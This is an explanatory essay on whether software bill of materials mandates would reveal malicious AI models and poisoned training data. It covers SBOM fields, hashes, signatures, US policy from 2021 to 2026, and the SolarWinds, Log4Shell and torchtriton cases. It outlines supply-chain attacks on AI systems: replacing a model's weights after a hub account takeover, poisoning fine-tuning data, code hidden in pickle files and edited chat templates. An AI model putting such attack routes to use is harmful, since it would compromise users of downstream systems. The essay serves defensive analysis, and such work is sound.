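# Would software bill of materials mandates have exposed malicious AI models and poisoned training data?

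## What a software bill of materials records, and what an AI system adds

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their producers, versions and dependencies. Programmers build most applications partly from packages that other people maintain, and those packages rely on further packages, so the finished product may contain hundreds of components that its buyers have never heard of. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an SBOM as a nested list of ingredients, because an ingredient can have ingredients of its own.

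An SBOM is mainly useful when someone finds a flaw in a package, because an organisation can then search its SBOMs to see which of its systems contain that package. *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (US Department of Commerce, 2021) describes identifying known vulnerabilities and risks as the primary security use of SBOMs.

A deliberate attack is harder to find this way than an accidental flaw. The attacker adds a harmful component to the sound ones, often under a familiar name, and for a while nobody else knows it is there. AI systems add another difficulty because some of their most important parts are files of numbers and collections of text, which the tools that compile SBOMs mostly leave out.

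### A small application and its list

A hypothetical company sells a customer-service chat assistant with four main ingredients. Flask, a web framework, receives requests from customers' browsers and sends back replies. PyTorch, a software library, does the arithmetic of neural networks. The third ingredient is a language model from a public hub, a website where people share models. A stranger fine-tuned the model, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, and then published it. The fourth is the dataset of customer-service conversations used for the fine-tuning. The company never downloads this dataset, which affects the product only through the model.

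A developer at the company now runs a tool to produce an SBOM. *TAIBOM* (2025) describes some tools that read package metadata, build files and container images (bundles that hold an application and everything it needs to run), and others that analyse compiled programs or source code. In a Python project, the obvious place to start is the manifest, a short file in which developers declare the packages they use. This one lists Flask, PyTorch and the library that fetches models from the hub. The tool records these and then follows their dependencies. Flask relies on Jinja, a package that fills in text templates, so Jinja gets an entry too. Each entry gives the package's supplier, name and version, and the component that includes it.

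The model does not appear in the manifest. The application loads it with a single line of code that passes the model's name to a loading function, which downloads the files when the program first runs. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 401 open-source projects that use pre-trained models for their core functions and found that 58.9% named those models only in source code. Another 21.2% (85 projects) declared all their models somewhere else, but 62 of those did so only in documentation, which SBOM tools generally do not read. Only 12% stated which version of a model they used.

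These were popular open-source projects, and a commercial supplier with a compliance department may keep better records. A tool that analyses source code might also find the line that loads the model, though not easily if the program chooses its model at run time. But a tool that relies on manifests will miss the model that generates the answers, even though it lists every package in the company's product.

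Under CISA's guidance, an SBOM can pass as complete without listing an AI model. The guidance counts AI systems as possible components, but it allows an SBOM to exclude files that are not code, and it acknowledges that AI systems may have components its minimum elements do not capture. A developer can still add the model by hand.

### What arrives with a model

The line of code that loads a model fetches a folder of files. In supply-chain language, an artifact is a file or set of files that one party passes to another. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) notes that a model's folder may contain weights, configuration, tokenizer files, custom code, evaluation material, datasets and deployment instructions, and that some of these files are inert while others can execute.

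The model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that the model learned in training, and they determine its behaviour. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes weights from training scripts and configurations, which a person can read to work out what they do. Nobody can infer a model's behaviour from inspecting its weights alone. This matters for any inventory, because a reviewer who opens the weights of the customer-service model sees columns of decimals, and would see much the same in a model with hidden faults.

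Model weights are distributed in a serialised file, which stores a program's data so that it can be loaded later. The file's format affects safety. Loading a file in pickle, Python's built-in serialisation format, can run code contained in the file before anyone uses the model. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the weights and a description of their layout, with no executable code.

The folder that holds a model's weights also contains a configuration file, typically named config.json, which *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes as the model's structural blueprint. The loading software reads this file to determine the structure of the network that the weights belong to. Some folders also include custom Python code for models that the standard library does not support.

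Chat models come with another small file or setting, the chat template. A language model continues a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), so the template holds rules for converting a conversation into one sequence, with markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two models, fine-tuned from the same original, that need different markers and perform far worse with the wrong ones. Editing the template therefore changes what the model reads in every conversation. Hugging Face's announcement *Chat Templates* says the template is saved as text in the Jinja language. The invented company's SBOM lists Jinja, because Flask depends on it, but omits the template that Jinja processes each time a customer sends a message.

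The folder was built from artifacts that the company may never see. The stranger began with a base model, a general model that a larger organisation had trained on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is one way to derive a model from another. Cesarano and Monperrus also describe adapters, small add-on files that work only with the exact base model they were trained on, and merged models, which average the weights of several parents and inherit from all of them. A fine-tuned model also depends on at least two sets of training data, its own and its base model's.

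The main public hub is the Hugging Face Hub, whose *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in autumn 2026. The hub keeps each model or dataset in a version-controlled folder, so the owner can upload new files under the same name and the hub preserves the history. A developer who wants one particular version has to pin it, which means fixing the dependency to an exact version or hash so that later upstream changes do not come through. In the study by Yasmin and colleagues, the 12% of projects that stated a version had at least partly done this. The rest relied on the default set by the hub or loading library.

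### What a hash, a signature and an attestation prove

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file that changes if any byte of the file changes. With SHA-256, a common method, the value is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. If the company records the hash of the weights when it tests the model, it can compute the hash again after every later download and compare the two. A match means, for all practical purposes, that the file is the one it tested. The Department of Commerce suggests comparing a component's hash in this way with that of "a known, trusted version".

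The comparison shows only whether two files are the same, not whether either is safe. If the model was already harmful when the stranger uploaded it, the hash will still match for everyone who downloads it. The reference value also has to come from somewhere the attacker does not control, because an intruder who can replace a file on a web page can usually replace the hash printed beside it.

In a reproducible build of ordinary software, the same source code and build environment always yield the same bytes, so an outsider can rebuild the program and compare its hash with that of the supplier's copy. A mismatch reveals tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for trained models because small variations in the order and rounding of calculations accumulate over millions of training steps, so two untampered runs of the same procedure produce different weights. A model's hash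 therefore identifies the file but doesn't show how it was made.

A digital signature links a file to a person or organisation. It proves cryptographically that the holder of a given key approved exactly these bytes. By checking a signature on the model, the company could learn that the file came from whoever controls the publisher's key, but not whether the publisher was honest or careful, or whether a thief had taken the key. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an attacker inside a legitimate build system can insert malicious code and still obtain valid signatures, because that system did produce the file.

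An SBOM can also carry a signature. CISA describes the signature's purpose as assurance that the named signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. The signature does not establish that the SBOM is accurate or complete, so it can be valid even if the SBOM omits the model.

A supplier attestation is a supplier's formal statement about how its product was made, for instance that it was built on secured machines. The attestation itself proves only that the supplier made the statement, which gives a customer someone to hold responsible if it is false. A provenance record is more specific. It lists where an artifact came from and which steps and inputs produced it. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) describes software provenance as verifiable metadata on how an artifact was built, by whom and with what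 inputs. Both attestations and provenance records depend on trust in the party that issues them. As Cesarano and Monperrus put it, trust moves from the artifact to the attestor, and an adversary who controls the training environment can obtain valid provenance for a corrupted training run.

### Two inventories, four questions, four outcomes

There are two inventories worth testing against real attacks. The mandated inventory is an SBOM that meets the 2021 US minimum elements, the version in force during most of the federal push for SBOMs. It identifies components and recommends a hash of each without requiring one. The AI inventory is an SBOM extended to models and datasets, as the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set it out in May 2026. Many writers call it an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM. For the chat assistant, the two would look roughly like this:

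| Part of the application | Mandated inventory | AI inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Flask, PyTorch and their dependencies | Supplier, name, version | The same, with AI-specific entries added |
| Weights of the fine-tuned model | Usually absent | Producer, version, hash |
| Configuration file and chat template | Usually absent | No entry of their own |
| Base model | Usually absent | Named in the model's lineage |
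| Fine-tuning dataset | Absent | Name, origin and hash, if the publisher discloses them |

Even the AI inventory can miss a change to the chat template. The G7 group suggests a hash of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so an author who hashes only the weights has completed the field. Someone could then rewrite the template without changing the hash.

Whether an inventory would have made a difference to a particular attack depends on four questions.

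1. Did the duty to provide an inventory bind anyone in the chain? A rule for US federal suppliers can reach the company if it sells to a federal agency. It does not reach the stranger who uploaded the model. The G7 elements are voluntary and bind nobody, so for the AI inventory one has to ask whom a mandate would have bound.
2. Would the inventory have listed the artifact?
3. Would the artifact's entry have differed from the entry for a clean one? If an attacker alters a package but keeps its name and version number, an entry without a hash stays exactly as it was.
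4. Would someone have compared the entry, in time, with information that revealed the difference? That information has to come from outside the inventory, for example from a trusted hash, a list of approved components or a public warning.

Suppose an intruder takes over the stranger's account on the hub and replaces the weights of the customer-service model. The mandated inventory has no entry for the model, so the attack counts as missed. The AI inventory includes the original file's hash, but whether the attack is exposed depends on what the company does with that hash.

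If the company's loading script checks each download against the recorded hash and refuses a file that does not match, the attack is blocked, meaning the inventory has stopped the file before use. (A company that pins the hash in its own code gets the same protection without an inventory.) If the script loads the file, but an employee later notices the mismatch and traces it to the intruder, the attack is exposed, meaning the inventory has revealed it without an outside warning. This takes some work, because an honest update by the stranger would also change the hash. If nobody at the company looks until researchers publish a warning, and a search of its inventories then turns up the bad file, the attack is located. If the company files the inventory away and never consults it, the attack is missed here as well.

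Poisoning would be harder to catch. Before the stranger begins fine-tuning, the attacker plants training data that makes the resulting model behave as the attacker wants. The model on the hub then never had a clean version, so every hash matches and the inventory has no earlier entry that would reveal a change. The AI inventory may still name the dataset. If it does, and someone later discovers and announces the planted data, the company can find out that its chat assistant was built from it, possibly long after the assistant went into service.

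## The US requirement for software inventories, 2021 to 2026

Executive Order 14028, which President Joe Biden signed in May 2021, and the memoranda that implemented it required suppliers to sign a statement about how they develop their software. Each federal agency could decide whether to require an SBOM as well. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the order when they describe it as mandating SBOMs for software sold to federal agencies. In January 2026 the government withdrew the requirement for the signed statement, but agencies could still ask for an SBOM.

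### The order of May 2021

The order followed an attack in which intruders reached federal agencies through software updates from the supplier SolarWinds. An executive order instructs government agencies and puts no direct duty on private companies, so this one relied on federal guidance and purchasing (Federal Register, 2021). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, had to issue guidance on ten topics in secure software development, including giving the purchaser an SBOM for each product, directly or on a public website. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, then had to take steps to make agencies follow the guidance when they bought software.

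Later steps would have placed firmer obligations on suppliers. The Department of Homeland Security had a year to propose wording for the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the purchasing rules that most of the federal government shares. Once a final rule was in place, agencies were to remove noncompliant products from their standing contracts. In January 2025 Biden was still ordering officials to recommend such contract language. In the meantime, a supplier had to give an agency an SBOM only if its contract with that agency required one.

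The order also gave the Department of Commerce 60 days to publish the minimum elements of an SBOM. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which had been bringing companies together on the subject since 2018, took on the work. NTIA (2021) asked for public comments by 17 June, and the department published the final text on 12 July.

That text requires seven fields. Four identify a component by its supplier, name, version, and any other unique identifier that helps to look it up in a database. A fifth gives the dependency relationship, which shows what software includes the component. The last two give the SBOM's author and the time it was made. NTIA's preliminary list also included a cryptographic hash of each component, but the final version made the hash a recommended extra. The US Department of Commerce said that requiring hashes posed practical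 difficulties, because a tool that analyses a finished program may not have access to the original component, and because the source code and compiled form of the same package have different hashes.

The department's other requirements were also minimal. An SBOM had to list at least the top-level dependencies, the packages that a product uses directly, with enough detail to trace the packages beneath them. If the author did not know whether a component had further dependencies, the author had to note this in the SBOM. The department said buyers should be "explicitly tolerant of the occasional incidental error". For cloud software, it recommended in the short run only that providers assert that they keep an internal SBOM. This matters for AI because customers who use a language model through an online service never receive its files, and they would not receive a list of them either.

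The department also wrote that the minimum elements should not be read as creating new federal requirements. The term "mandated inventory" is therefore too strong, since only a contract or a separate law could make a supplier produce one.

### A compulsory statement and an optional list

OMB's September 2022 memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from a software producer before using its software. The rule covered software developed, or changed in a major version, after the date of the memorandum. SBOMs were among the documents that agencies could request "as needed". An SBOM "may be required by the agency in solicitation requirements", depending on how critical the software was or on the agency's judgement. If an agency asked for an SBOM, the supplier had to use one of the data formats in the 2021 minimum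 elements, and the agency had to keep the file unless the supplier published it.

Agencies were originally to collect attestations for critical software within 270 days and for all other software within a year. OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (M-23-16, 2023) changed those deadlines to three and six months after the approval of a common form. CISA released that form, the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024), on 11 March 2024, which put the deadlines at roughly June and September of that year, more than three years after the executive order.

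On the form, as CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) set it out, the chief executive or a deputy with authority to bind the company attests to four practices:

- The company builds its software in secured environments, with measures such as multi-factor authentication and monitoring.
- It makes a good-faith effort to maintain trusted supplies of source code.
- It maintains provenance for its own code and for third-party components "to the greatest extent feasible".
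- It checks for vulnerabilities with automated tools or comparable processes, and it runs a programme through which outsiders can report them.

A wilfully false answer could be a crime. A company could submit an approved outside assessor's report instead of a signature. If a company could not attest to everything, it could document the gaps and a plan to close them. The form contains no request for an SBOM.

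Agencies needed no attestation for open-source software that they obtained directly and free of charge, or for other free, publicly available software. An agency could therefore download a free model from a public hub without any statement from the person who uploaded it. M-22-18 also defined software as firmware, operating systems, applications, application services and products containing software, and it is doubtful whether a file containing only model weights falls under any of these.

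If the hypothetical company with the customer-service assistant had sold its product to an agency in late 2024, it would have had to sign the form, but the stranger who fine-tuned its model would not have. Under M-23-16, agencies did not have to collect attestations from component makers, because OMB reasoned that the producer of the finished product was best placed to ensure its security. The company would have attested that it recorded the provenance of third-party components as far as feasible. For a model by a pseudonymous author who disclosed little, that record might have been only a name and a download date. The agency would have learned that the model existed only if it had also demanded an SBOM and the SBOM had listed the model.

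### Two orders in 2025 and the repeal of January 2026

Four days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144, published in the Federal Register as *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). According to the order, some suppliers commit to secure practices but leave well-known, exploitable flaws in their products. To check their attestations, the order proposed that suppliers send CISA machine-readable versions, supporting evidence and a list of their federal customers. CISA would continuously test a sample, the National Cyber Director would publish the results with the suppliers' names, and failed attestations could be referred to the Attorney General. The order's provisions on third-party software do not mention SBOMs. TechTarget's *Biden order gives CISA software supply chain 'teeth'* described the order as a last-minute attempt to rescue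 the 2021 programme after three years of dithering in the industry.

The checks never began. On 6 June 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), which removed the provisions on submitting and validating attestations. On Biden's timetable, the officials responsible for the purchasing rules would still have been considering the new contract language. Trump's order did not amend Executive Order 14028. In an accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025), the White House complained of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes".

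The June order's AI provision gave several departments until November 2025 to add vulnerabilities and compromises in AI software to their existing processes for managing vulnerabilities, partly by sharing the technical signs of a compromised AI system. Defenders need such warnings to locate an attack using a software inventory.

OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05) rescinded both earlier memoranda on 23 January 2026. Each agency now sets its own security requirements according to its risks. It may still use the attestation form, and it may write contracts that require a producer to supply a current SBOM on request. Each agency must still maintain a complete inventory of its software and hardware, but this inventory records the products in use and need not list their components.

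The repeal changed little for SBOMs. An agency could require one when it invited bids in 2022, and it can require one by contract in 2026. The repeal did end the universal duty to attest and the common rules on formats and record-keeping. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the practical effect for suppliers as a move from uniform requirements to a decentralised, agency-by-agency approach. Two agencies buying the same chat assistant may now ask for different documents, and one may not ask for any.

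A footnote in M-26-05 could be useful for AI. It advises agencies that request an SBOM from a cloud provider to specify one that covers the production environment at run time. The hypothetical chat assistant downloads its model only when it first starts, so an SBOM from an earlier stage could not record the files that arrived. A run-time SBOM could list them because the model is on the machine by then, though the tool would still have to recognise it as a component.

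### What changed in the July 2026 minimum elements

Six months after the repeal, CISA published new minimum elements, dated 29 July 2026. The National Security Agency, the FBI and fifteen agencies from thirteen other countries were co-authors. The text replaces the 2021 version and raises the number of fields from seven to seventeen.

| What the SBOM should record | 2021 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
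| Origin of a component | Supplier name | Component producer |
| Identity of a component | Name, version, other identifiers where they exist | Name, version, at least one identifier |
| Relationship between components | Dependency relationship | Dependency relationship |
| Exact contents | No required field | Hash value and hash algorithm |
| Terms of use | No required field | Licence |
| Author of the SBOM | Name | Name and digital signature |
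| Date and edition of the SBOM | Timestamp | Timestamp and SBOM version |
| Method of making the SBOM | No required field | Tool name and version, stage of the software's life, data format and its version |
| How far down the list goes | Top-level dependencies at least | All components, including indirect dependencies |

Of these changes, the hash bears most directly on attacks, because it can show that someone has altered a package without changing its name or version. The new rule on depth also helps, because attackers often reach a product through a package several steps down, and the 2021 minimum allowed an SBOM to stop after the first step. CISA now expects the list to be complete enough that if a newly reported flaw affects a component not on it, the buyer can conclude that the product is safe from that flaw.

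Under the 2026 text, a supplier that leaves a field empty should state whether it does not know the answer or is withholding it. A buyer may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the supplier withholds essential data about a component. If the SBOM for a public chatbot listed its model's producer as unknown, the buyer would have reasonable grounds for further questions.

### Weights and datasets under the 2026 text

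The minimum elements are voluntary. CISA writes that they "do not create new requirements", and that they refine how organisations generate and request SBOMs. An agency can copy the seventeen fields into a contract, but if it doesn't, its supplier can ignore them.

Even a supplier that fully follows CISA's guidance can omit a model's weights, because an SBOM "may exclude non-code files". That permission covers a safetensors file, which is clearly not code, and a plain-text dataset of customer-service conversations. A pickle file is harder to classify because it can carry code, and CISA offers no definition that settles the question. The guidance names configuration files as an example of security-relevant files that an SBOM may include, and a supplier could reasonably put a chat template in the same category. In each case, the supplier decides whether to include the file.

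Because suppliers may leave datasets out of an SBOM, buyers cannot reliably draw the conclusion CISA wants them to draw, that an unlisted component is absent from the software. Suppose researchers announce that somebody has poisoned a popular dataset, and a buyer searches its SBOMs and finds no mention of it. The missing entry is almost worthless as evidence that the buyer's software is unaffected, although it would be good evidence if the component were a Python package. The rule about unknown and withheld information does not solve this problem, because it applies only to the fields of listed components.

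Even when a supplier lists the model, the hash in the SBOM may not cover the weights. CISA defines the hash value as the result of applying a hash algorithm to an "executable component artifact", and weights are not executable. A supplier who took the definition literally might hash the Python code that loads the model, and that hash would stay the same if an intruder replaced the weights. Another might report the hash as unknown because there is no executable to hash. A careful supplier would hash the weights file, which nothing in the guidance forbids, but a buyer reading the SBOM could not assume that this had happened.

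A dataset fits the definition even less well. It may consist of thousands of non-executable files, and the supplier, like the chat-assistant company, may never have had a copy.

CISA and its partners note that documentation such as model cards could add useful supply-chain data. They added no AI fields to this document, however, and refer readers to the separate G7 guidance.

### What real SBOMs contain

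Requiring software inventories matters less if the inventories are poor, and recent studies suggest that many are. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which only 7% of SBOM files contained all seven of the fairly simple facts required by the 2021 minimum.

The tools are part of the explanation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested three widely used SBOM generators, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on the same set of JavaScript and Rust projects. It compared the results with each project's lockfile, a file in which a package manager records the exact version of everything it has installed. It reports that the tools produced substantially different lists of a project's dependencies. Without a lockfile, the lists differed even more, or the tool returned an empty SBOM. None of the three ever filled in the supplier field, which is compulsory under the 2021 minimum.

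An empty supplier field is a serious defect when the concern is a deliberate attack, because the publisher's identity may be the only visible difference between a real package and a malicious imitation. The same applies to models on a public hub, where two accounts can offer files under nearly identical names.

*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) also found that, on average, the packages reported by different tools agreed in only 7.84% to 12.77% of cases. Low agreement does not establish which tool was right, and some of it reflects different views of what belongs on the list. *Mind the Gap* partly blames the standards, which do not say precisely which dependencies to include or how to arrange them. However, a buyer can hardly tell a legitimate difference in scope from an omission.

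Much AI software uses Python, and many Python projects declare their packages in a file called requirements.txt. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that Trivy and Syft detected only the packages listed in that file with an exact version number. They missed the packages that those packages needed in turn. If the chat-assistant company had written "Flask, version 3 or later", both tools would have left out Flask and the template library it needs, Jinja. The company's SBOM would then have been missing ordinary code as well as the model.

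SBOM tools also miss some of the software in container images. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 images from the public collection Docker Hub, in which 51% contained at least one package installed by hand. Prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of these installations. The tools look for the traces that a package manager leaves, and software that someone has copied in leaves none. Much the same is true of a folder of model weights that a developer copies into an image.

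The errors also distort the search for known flaws, the use SBOMs are best suited to. *Software Dark Matter* describes a comparison in which nine tools examined the same application and reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies. A security team working from the shortest list might miss something dangerous, and a team working from the longest would probably spend weeks on entries that pose no risk. The US Department of Commerce noted in 2021 that, according to some suppliers' data, only a small share of vulnerable components affect security where the software runs.

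These results come mostly from open-source projects and from tools running without human help. A commercial supplier may correct the output by hand, and a team that generates its SBOM during the build, from a complete lockfile, should do much better than these averages. Still, CISA dropped an earlier tolerance for mistakes on the grounds that data quality had improved so much that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". *Mind the Gap*, published within two months of that statement, gives little support for it.

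Much less is known about what happens to an SBOM after delivery. These studies examine documents and tools, not whether buyers open the file during an incident. The federal rules did little to encourage agencies to use SBOMs. Under M-22-18, an agency had to keep any SBOM it required, consider accepting one that another agency had collected, and plan training for staff who would review them. The memorandum did not require agencies to search SBOMs when a new warning came out, so an agency could have complied fully and still missed an attack that a search would have found.

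### Binding duties in medicine and in Europe

Some suppliers must produce an SBOM under laws unrelated to federal purchasing. In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the requirement took effect in March 2023. It applies to a "cyber device", roughly a medical device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be open to attack. When a manufacturer applies for permission to sell such a device, it must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The requirement has the force that the federal purchasing programme lacked, because a company that fails to comply risks being unable to sell its device. However, the SBOM goes to the FDA, so the hospital that runs the device may need to ask the manufacturer for it separately.

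The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies much more broadly. It covers "products with digital elements", which include most commercial software and connected hardware, and requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in a product's technical documentation. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the main obligations, including the SBOM, apply from 11 December 2027. The SBOM need list only top-level dependencies, the minimum that CISA has just abandoned. Manufacturers do not have to publish it, but market surveillance authorities can demand to see it.

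Neither law's SBOM provision mentions weights or datasets. A manufacturer could list a model as a component, and a regulator might well ask for that, but the provisions are written about software. Meeting the European requirement will also depend on the tools that performed badly in the studies. *Mind the Gap* warns that these tools may put publishers in breach of the act with no way for them to notice.

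### The charge of unproven and burdensome rules

In M-26-05, OMB said the 2022 memorandum had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". OMB also said the old policy had kept agencies from developing their own assurance requirements and had neglected threats from insecure hardware. M-26-05 gives no figures for the burden and cites no study of the old policy's results.

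CISA estimated that the paperwork would take 3 hours and 20 minutes per response, including the time to gather the information, and one response could cover a company's entire product range. The cost of that time is trivial compared with the value of most federal contracts. The estimate leaves out the cost of doing what the form describes, and a small company that first had to separate its build environments and install new monitoring would have spent far more. But those are security investments, and it is odd to count them as accounting.

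The complaint about burden is even weaker for SBOMs, because the memorandum never required every supplier to provide one. Running a generator takes little effort, but producing an accurate SBOM takes more, because the tools leave the supplier field blank and lose track of indirect dependencies, and someone has to fill the gaps by hand. Full compliance with all seven fields could have taken considerable work, but there is little sign that agencies demanded it.

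The stronger half of the criticism is that the scheme was "unproven". The universal duty to attest ran for only about sixteen months, from its final deadline in September 2024 to the repeal, and nobody tested the statements systematically. In his January 2025 order, Biden acknowledged that suppliers could make commitments and still leave known flaws unfixed. Both administrations saw much the same weakness, but Biden wanted to verify the statements and Trump's officials wanted to stop collecting them. Verification would have produced evidence about whether the scheme worked, so the repeal removed the best chance of finding out.

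Supporters' main argument for SBOMs is speed. CISA argues that an organisation with SBOMs can quickly check whether it uses a vulnerable component, "significantly improving response time compared to organizations without SBOMs". The reasoning is sound, since the alternative can be searching hundreds of systems for a single library, but CISA gives no measurement of the improvement. The check also works only for components that the SBOM lists. SBOM tools agree on perhaps a tenth of packages, so a quick search can give the wrong answer.

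CISA also calls SBOMs a necessary step that will not resolve every problem in the supply chain. The 2021 text similarly argued that starting at once was better than waiting for perfection. That was a fair argument for a first version, but it is less convincing five years later, because only 7% of the files in the study that Zhang and colleagues cite met that version's minimum.

The evidence therefore supports OMB's complaint that the benefits had not been shown, but gives much less support to the claim that the burden was heavy. It also suggests that repeal was poorly suited to fixing the problems with SBOMs in particular. Letting each agency decide separately does not address their main defects, which are incomplete data and uncertainty about whether recipients use them.

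## Compromised code: SolarWinds, Log4Shell and poisoned Python packages

SBOMs are mainly used to find known flaws in named components. In December 2021, seven months after Biden's order, organisations around the world had to work out which of their systems contained Log4j, a common software library with a dangerous flaw. An SBOM is well suited to that search. It would have been little use against the attack on SolarWinds a year earlier, because the intruders altered the supplier's product without changing its list of components.

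Attackers plant malicious code in Python packages that AI developers use, as they did at SolarWinds. But once someone notices the code, users can often find the affected systems by the package's name and version, as with Log4j.

### Log4Shell: finding a flawed library

Log4j records events in Java programs, such as failed logins. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature that let log messages fetch data from another server. Anyone who could get a program to log a specially written message could make it download and run any code they chose. According to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts the project, on 24 November 2021. The flaw, nicknamed Log4Shell, became public on 9 December. Apache released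 a repaired version the next day, but one company had seen a jump in scanning for vulnerable systems within two hours of the flaw becoming public.

Upgrading Log4j took work, and many teams first had to find it. Developers had built it into thousands of other packages, so an organisation could be running Log4j without having chosen it, and Apache does not know who uses its software. CISA resorted to a public list of vulnerable products, to which outside researchers contributed. One federal cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its entire Log4j response. That total does not show how much time good SBOMs would have saved, but finding Log4j was clearly a large part of the problem for many organisations.

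An SBOM that listed Log4j with its version would have helped repeatedly, because researchers kept finding further flaws. Users needed version 2.15.0 on 10 December, 2.16.0 on 14 December, 2.17.0 on 18 December and 2.17.1 by the end of the month. A team with searchable SBOMs could have run a new query each time. Even an SBOM from the previous spring would usually still have been right, since the flaw had been in Log4j for eight years. But an SBOM that met the 2021 minimum could have omitted Log4j, because suppliers were allowed to list only top-level dependencies and Log4j was often further down.

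The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used one to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The Board pointed to inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of automation among the recipients. This is weak evidence against SBOMs in principle, because the minimum elements were only five months old at the time and few suppliers can have adopted them. Still, although Log4Shell seems an ideal use for SBOMs, it can only be cited as a case where they could have helped. The organisations that coped best already knew, by one means or another, where they used Log4j.

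The answers to the four questions are fairly clear. In December 2021, nobody was under a general duty to supply an SBOM. A sufficiently deep SBOM would have listed Log4j. Every copy of a vulnerable version had the same flaw, so the entry did not need to distinguish a compromised copy from a clean one. Apache's warning provided the information to check the entry against. The best possible outcome was therefore "located", but the actual outcome for the SBOM users in the inquiry was "missed".

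### SolarWinds: an ordinary list for an altered product

SolarWinds sells Orion, which companies and agencies use to monitor their networks. Intruders had access to SolarWinds by September 2019 and ran test code there until November, according to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*. In February 2020 they began inserting malicious code into Orion.

*SUNSPOT*, a report by CrowdStrike, a security company that worked on the investigation, explains how they did it. The intruders left a program on a build server, a machine that turns source code into the finished product. Every second, it checked whether the server had started to build Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with a version containing the malicious code, known as Sunburst, and put the original back after the build, so a developer who later opened the file would have seen nothing wrong. Before replacing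 the file, the program checked the original's hash, because a mismatch could have broken the build and alerted the developers. It also suppressed compiler warnings that the new lines might have caused.

SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers through its normal updates, as Krebs on Security (2021) describes.

An SBOM for one of these releases would have listed the same components as before, because the intruders hid their code inside one of SolarWinds' own components instead of adding a new one. A hash would not have exposed the code either, because SolarWinds would have computed it from the finished file, which already contained Sunburst, and every customer's copy would have matched. To detect the change by comparing files, someone would have needed a second build made from the clean source on a machine the intruders did not control.

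The security company FireEye notified SolarWinds on 12 December 2020, about ten months after the first malicious build and six months after the intruders had removed their code from SolarWinds' systems. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* then listed the affected versions of Orion. Customers could then locate the problem as easily with a plain register of installed products as with an SBOM, because Orion was the product itself rather than a component. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains that its early figure of up to 18,000 potentially vulnerable customers came from download records. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* reports the company's later estimate that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100.

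So SBOMs would have missed the attack that prompted the executive order. The order's requirement for secure build environments addressed the actual weakness much more directly.

### Known flaws and planted code

A vulnerability like Log4Shell is usually a mistake, and it does no harm until somebody exploits it. It can sit in a product for years, so a team can still find it using an old software bill of materials. Upgrading the system before an attacker exploits the vulnerability prevents the damage.

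An attacker who plants code chooses when to strike. The damage may be done within minutes of installation, before anyone else knows that the version is malicious, and removing the package afterwards does not recover a stolen password. An SBOM search is still valuable in this case, but it produces a list of probable victims rather than the list of systems to repair that it would produce for an accidental flaw such as Log4Shell.

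### Three attacks on packages that AI developers use

All three attacks went through the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public collection from which pip, Python's standard installer, fetches packages by default.

Besides stable releases, PyTorch publishes nightly builds for developers who want the newest features. The Linux nightly builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name, and pip gave PyPI's copy precedence. Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) classifies this as dependency confusion, a technique that doesn't require a break-in.

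PyTorch (2022) warned everyone who had used pip to install the Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December. The impostor package collected system details, up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory and the keys for logging in to other machines, and sent them out inside internet address lookups. It ran only if a program loaded it explicitly, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed it lost no data. The maintainers learned of it at about 4:40pm GMT on 30 December, about 113 to 137 hours after the exposure began, depending on what time it started on 25 December. In their account, they do not give the number of downloads or say who reported the package. According to Wiz, the package's creator denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data.

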